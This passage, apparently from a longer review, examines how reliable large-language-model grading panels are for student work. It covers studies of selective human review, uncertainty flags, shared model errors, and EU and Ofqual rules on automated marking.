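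Comparisons may not eliminate central tendency either. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* covers an assessment of seven- and eight-year-olds in which almost half the schools chose AI judges. Both groups of schools averaged 493, but the standard deviation was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The schools weren't assigned at random, so the pupils may have differed. In the company's first national history assessment, the AI agreed with 77% of teachers' choices, compared with about 85% for writing. Without a figure for how often history teachers agreed with one another, it's hard to tell whether the AI was worse or the essays were harder to judge.

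Comparative judgement doesn't use a mark scheme, as No More Marking notes in discussing practice exams. It can test whether a panel's totals put lesson plans in the right order, but not whether a plan given a 3 for critical reflection fits the rubric's description of a 3. Experts could get closer to testing that by comparing plans on one criterion at a time, including some plans whose level is already known.

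### Predicting later performance

If scores measure a lasting ability, they should predict how well the same students do later. No More Marking routinely finds correlations above 0.7 between pupils' results on one human-judged writing assessment and the next. When a model gave each piece a mark, the correlation was 0.5. About 23,000 pupils then took one assessment judged by humans in February and another judged by either humans or AI in October. The company reports high correlations between the two assessments, whether humans or AI judged the second.

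No More Marking has each piece judged several times, so the improvement over direct marking may come from the repeated judging rather than from comparing pieces in pairs. Averaging the same number of direct marks might have achieved some of the same gain.

Prediction also can't rule out a bias that persists from one test to the next. Two tests that measured only handwriting, for example, would predict each other very well. An outcome that depends on the ability in question but not on essay writing would be more convincing. For the Trento trainees, observers who haven't seen their plans could rate how well they adapt their own lessons in a classroom. Researchers could then check whether the panel's scores or the experts' scores better predicted those ratings.

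Such a test would need far more students than one small class has. With 35 students, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.78, which is too wide to distinguish a good panel from a mediocre one.

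## Sending doubtful work to a human grader

A panel that grades some assignments badly can still be useful if its users can tell which grades to distrust. Under selective review, the panel grades every assignment, a person regrades those whose grades look doubtful, and the other students keep the panel's grade. This works only if the grades that look doubtful are the ones most likely to be wrong.

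### The procedure on 200 assignments

1. Correct each model's usual severity, then measure how far apart the panel's scores are for each assignment.
2. Set a threshold, preferably by trying several on work that people have already graded.
3. Send every assignment above the threshold to a person, who grades it without seeing the panel's scores.
4. Accept the panel's grade for the rest.
5. Have a person grade a random sample of the accepted assignments in the same way.

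Suppose a panel of three models marks 200 essays out of 100, and 40 of its marks are wrong, meaning they differ by more than 5 points from the mark experienced markers would agree on. A person needs 15 minutes per essay, so grading all 200 by hand would take 50 hours. The invented figures below compare three thresholds for the gap between the panel's highest and lowest marks on an essay. The hours include time to audit 30 accepted essays.

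| Flag if the gap exceeds | Essays flagged | Errors caught | Confident errors left | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 marks | 20 | 14 | 26 | 37.5 |
| 8 marks | 50 | 28 | 12 | 30 |
| 5 marks | 100 | 34 | 6 | 17.5 |

With a threshold of 8 marks, a person regrades 50 essays and finds 28 errors. Fifty essays chosen at random would contain 10 errors on average, so the signal is useful. Lowering the threshold to 5 marks catches six more errors but takes another 12.5 hours, or about two hours per extra error.

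Human graders also make mistakes. If one in ten of the regraded marks is wrong, 5 of the 50 flagged essays will still have a wrong mark, and the class will have 17 wrong marks before the audit instead of 12.

The audit sample contains, on average, only 2.4 of the 12 confident errors, so it does little to correct them. Its purpose is to estimate how many there are, but 30 essays is a small sample even for that, with a 6% chance of containing none of the 12. A university should decide in advance how many errors in the audit would lead it to regrade the whole class.

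Correcting the panel's severity first is also fairer to students. If the panel is 2.5 marks harsher than people, as in the OpRaise study, a student whose essay goes to a human grader gains 2.5 marks on average just because the models disagreed about it.

### Spread among different models

Anghel and colleagues propose a rule with three outcomes for EvalCouncil, the Romanian system with an arbitrating model. The rule uses the average gap between panel members' scores and the distance between the arbiter's grade and the panel mean. The last column shows the result for 220 machine-learning answers, graded from 1 to 10.

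| Outcome | Condition | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Spread below the course median, and arbiter within 1 point of the panel mean | 90 |
| Brief check by one person | Anything in between | 104 |
| Decision by several graders | Spread in the top tenth for the course, or arbiter more than 2 points from the panel mean | 26 |

A person would still have to look at 59% of the answers. Much of this follows from the rule itself, because half the answers in any course will be at or above the median spread, so the workload would be much the same however well the panel graded. Anghel and colleagues don't report how often the accepted grades matched the human ones, so it is unclear whether the rule sends the right answers to a person. They also sometimes describe the spread as disagreement among human graders. If that is what they mean, people would have to grade every answer before the rule could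 be applied, and it wouldn't save them any work.

The New York University council relies mainly on Claude and GPT-5, which usually agree. Ipeirotis and Rizakos flag an exam if, after the models' discussion, these two models' totals differ by more than 1 point out of 20. They also flag it if Gemini's total is more than 2 points from the midpoint of the other two. The wider limit for Gemini makes sense because it is usually more lenient, so a small gap between it and the others is little reason to doubt a particular exam's grade.

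The rule flagged one of the 37 exams in spring 2026. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that at this rate it would flag about 30 in 1,000, but the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one case. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost none to about 140 in 1,000. Discussion can hide the models' original disagreements, so it would be better to test a similar rule on their first scores, after adjusting for Gemini's leniency.

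### The SURE study

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested selective review on a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. They call their method SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation). They used 46 graduate students' answers to 130 questions across five assignments. Some questions required code and others explanations, and each answer could earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 point.

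Four of the researchers graded the answers independently, although one graded only two assignments. The reference score was the one they gave most often. They agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92 for individual answers.

Three small models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b, each scored every answer 20 times. A model's grade was its most common score, and its certainty was the percentage of the 20 scores that matched that grade. If 16 of the 20 scores were 0.75, the grade was 0.75 and the certainty was 80%. For the panel, the researchers pooled all 60 scores and repeatedly drew samples of 20 from them.

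They used the first assignment to find the threshold with the highest F1, a measure that balances errors caught against unnecessary reviews:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of wrong grades flagged, $FP$ the number of correct grades flagged, and $FN$ the number of wrong grades missed. In the example of 200 essays, F1 is 0.47, 0.62 and 0.49 for the three thresholds, so it is highest when 50 essays are flagged. But F1 gives equal weight to missed errors and unnecessary reviews. For a final exam, most teachers would rather spend 15 extra minutes than give a student the wrong grade, so they should flag more work than would maximise F1.

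The best thresholds varied, and the researchers used the median, 70% certainty, for the other four assignments. They simulated human review by replacing each flagged score with one from a randomly chosen human grader. The table shows how often the panel's assignment grades, on the Dutch scale of 1 to 10, fell within the range of the human grades.

| Assignment | In range without review | In range with review | Largest miss without review | Largest miss with review | Human time saved |
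|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 91% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 55–58% |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 44–50% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 26–29% |
| 5 (exam) | 48% | 85% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45–46% |

Korthals and colleagues report the time spent regrading instead of the share of answers regraded. Over these four assignments, people would still have spent about 54% of their usual grading time. An individual answer would then have had an estimated 93% chance of a correct score, compared with 91% to 95% for the human graders. On the easier first assignment, having people regrade only the doubtful answers saved 83% to 88% of grading time, but the researchers had tuned the threshold on that assignment.

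Some of the improvement was inevitable because the regraded scores came from the same people whose grades defined the acceptable range. Regrading almost any large part of the work would have moved grades into that range. The study didn't compare regrading the flagged work with regrading the same amount chosen at random. The evidence for the flags is that the panel's correct scores clustered at high certainty and its wrong ones at low certainty, with a fairly clear gap around the threshold.

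The flags worked less well for single models, which often gave the same wrong score nearly every time. With gpt-oss-20b alone, review would have saved 78% to 87% of the time, but only 52% to 80% of the grades would have been in range. Using different models helped, but giving the models different personalities or shuffling the rubric didn't.

### Stronger models change the trade-off

Korthals and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5, Codestral (a model specialised in code) and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model scored the answers to the last four assignments seven times. The table shows how many of the 46 students had a combined course grade within the human range. The last column shows how long regrading would have taken the grader who had spent 748 minutes on the full set.

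| | In range without review | In range with review | Minutes of regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 40 | 52 |
| Codestral | 0 | 6 | 372 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 18 | 111 |
| All three | 11 | 44 | 432 |

The panel with review gave the best grades, but it needed 380 more minutes of human work than GPT-5 with review to bring four more students into range. All of GPT-5's grades with review were already within half a point of the range. Many of the panel's flags probably came from the weaker models disagreeing with GPT-5 when GPT-5 was right. A panel of equally strong models might flag fewer answers unnecessarily, but its models might also make the same errors more often.

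Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models could make human review unnecessary. That may prove true for short programming answers with detailed rubrics. The claim is much harder to extend to essays, where the 2026 models in OpRaise still marked the best work about 12 marks too low.

### The study that found no usable signal

Dias, Breazeal and Rogers (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *A Multimodal, Uncertainty-Aware, and Transparent AI Grading Tool for Scalable Automated Grading*. They used 95 data-science assignments, made up of programming tasks, written answers and recorded mock job interviews. GPT-5.4 nano scored every question three times at a temperature of 0.3, and two people graded each assignment. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when all three scores agree and rises as they differ.

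They then checked whether uncertainty was higher when the model's score differed from the human average by at least 10%. The confidence intervals in the last row are approximate and were calculated from the published correlations.

| | Programming | Written | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Model at least 10% from the humans | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Average uncertainty for those assignments | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
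| Average uncertainty for the others | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty with the gap | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| 95% interval for that correlation | −0.03 to 0.58 | −0.30 to 0.42 | −0.54 to 0.15 |

For written and oral work, the model's uncertainty was slightly lower, on average, when its score was further from the human score. None of the differences in average uncertainty was significant. Only the programming correlation was significant in a one-sided test, and it would not have remained significant after a correction for testing three types of work.

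The samples are too small to show that uncertainty is useless. With 30 assignments, a true correlation of 0.3 would be significant in a one-sided test only about half the time. The intervals are consistent with a moderately useful signal in programming and written work, though a strong one in oral work is unlikely. Dias and colleagues limit their conclusion to this sample size and these settings.

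The settings also made a signal hard to find. Three scores can only all agree, split two to one or all differ, which gives a much cruder measure of disagreement than SURE's 20 scores. The human reference was also not very reliable. For programming, the intraclass correlation between the two graders was only 0.48, so some of the gaps probably reflect human error.

The model also scored almost every oral assignment below the human average, typically by about 15 percentage points. That gap was enough to put most of them in the high-disagreement group, however certain the model was. Subtracting the typical gap first would have tested more fairly whether uncertainty can identify unusual errors.

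Dias and colleagues conclude that the amount of human review should depend on the type of assignment. They would require a person to review oral work but accept programming scores automatically, because the model showed no significant severity in grading programming. This advice is hard to defend because 19 of the 35 programming scores differed from the human average by at least 10%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, a single model could repeat the same wrong score with confidence. SURE's flags worked best when different models scored the same answer, a setup Dias and colleagues didn't try.

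Asking a model how sure it is may take less computation than scoring the same answer repeatedly. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, found that stated confidence was also more reliable, although the models' ratings bunched at the high end, so the threshold for sending work to a person has to be set very precisely. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) adds that a model's confidence alone doesn't capture the uncertainty in an ambiguous answer. A vague answer that could earn either of two scores should go to a person even if the model is sure about one of them.

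### Errors that every model shares

No measure of disagreement can detect an error that all the models make. Let $t$ be the score an essay deserves, $b$ the panel's shared error and $e_j$ model $j$'s own error. Then

$$s_j = t + b + e_j, \qquad s_1 - s_2 = e_1 - e_2$$

An error shared by all the models doesn't affect the spread of their marks, which is the same whether they are all 2 marks too low or 20. In OpRaise, the models agreed most at Manchester Met, where their marks were furthest from the human ones, so a rule based on spread could have sent too little work to human graders where they were most needed.

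A random audit can find such errors because it selects essays regardless of whether the panel's marks were flagged as doubtful. If a panel pulls marks towards the middle, auditing extra essays from the top and bottom of its ranking also helps. The university should report the results for these extra essays separately, since including them would distort an estimate for the whole class.

When the audit finds a pattern, regrading a few papers isn't enough. In earlier work on the Amsterdam course, GPT-4o often penalised students who explained in their own words that a number can't be divided by zero, because the rubric required an explicit mention of "division by zero". Under that wording, 45% of the scores for the question were wrong. After Korthals and colleagues rewrote the criterion, 14% were wrong, although they also used different models. A panel using the old rubric might have agreed on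 many of those wrong scores. Fixing the rubric and running the panel again is far cheaper than having a person review every affected answer.

### What the law and exam regulators require

The EU's AI Act classes systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

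Under the Act's oversight rules, the people in charge must be able to override the system and must be aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. The rules don't require a person to regrade every assignment, and Korthals and colleagues argue that selective review fits them well. Their argument is easy to accept for the flagged work, but human oversight of the accepted work depends almost entirely on the audit.

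Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards, which usually include the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. A fail that ends a degree probably has a significant enough effect for the rule to apply, but a mark on one practice essay probably doesn't. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

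Under selective review, no person judges the accepted grades. They may still count as automated decisions in law even if a teacher signs them all off. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it.

England's exam rules are stricter. In January, Ofqual (2026) repeated its 2024 position that using AI alone to decide a student's mark breaks its regulations. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that this is because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who judges a learner's attainment. The rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves for regulated qualifications, but not ordinary university degrees, which are outside Ofqual's remit.

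An exam board therefore couldn't accept the panel's marks for 150 of 200 scripts without a human check. It could instead have people mark all 200 and use the panel to pick out marks that need a second look. People would still do all the first marking, but this might catch human errors that random double marking would miss.

Appeals are another obstacle. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. He also warned that the present system, in which students can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

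The industry is pressing for wider use. In a response to Ofqual, the digital assessment association eAA describes a system that automatically refers low-confidence answers to people and records every decision. It also points out that exams have never depended on one person's judgement alone.

### Acceptance by students and staff

The most detailed figures on student opinion come from the New York oral exams, where 30 students answered the 2025 survey and 32 answered the 2026 survey.

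| Student response | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI examiner felt like a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| Comfortable speaking to the AI | 23% | 44% |
| The exam tested actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| More stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Would prefer an AI oral exam | 13% | 25% |
| Would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |

Between the two surveys, Ipeirotis and Rizakos replaced a voice that students found aggressive and made the examiner less likely to ask several questions at once. These changes may explain the better ratings, but with so few students, the rise in perceived fairness could also be due to chance. More students in 2026 complained that adapting the questions to each person's answers was unfair.

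The students filled in the surveys before they saw their grades, so the results mainly describe what it was like to talk to the examiner. They don't show whether students would accept a grade from a panel, or whether they would mind if a person regraded a classmate's work but not theirs. Korthals and colleagues also say that certain writing styles might make an answer more likely to be flagged. They saw no obvious pattern but didn't test for one.

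One proposal is to involve students in the review. When a grade is uncertain, a student would see the models' scores, grade the answer against the same rubric, and send it to the teacher if the two grades differed. This might make the process easier to trust, and students could learn from applying the rubric. However, students have a reason not to challenge scores that are too high, so the teacher would still need to audit a random sample of scores.

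There is much less evidence about staff. No published survey appears to have asked university teachers whether they would take responsibility for grades that a panel gave with high confidence and no person had checked. Korthals and colleagues expect universities to be more open to selective review than to full automation, but they didn't ask any. The New York instructor accepted most of the stricter scores, but this is weak evidence because the course belonged to the team that built the system. Other teachers may care more about saving time, and a model's suggestions didn't save time for the teaching assistants in the economics trial.
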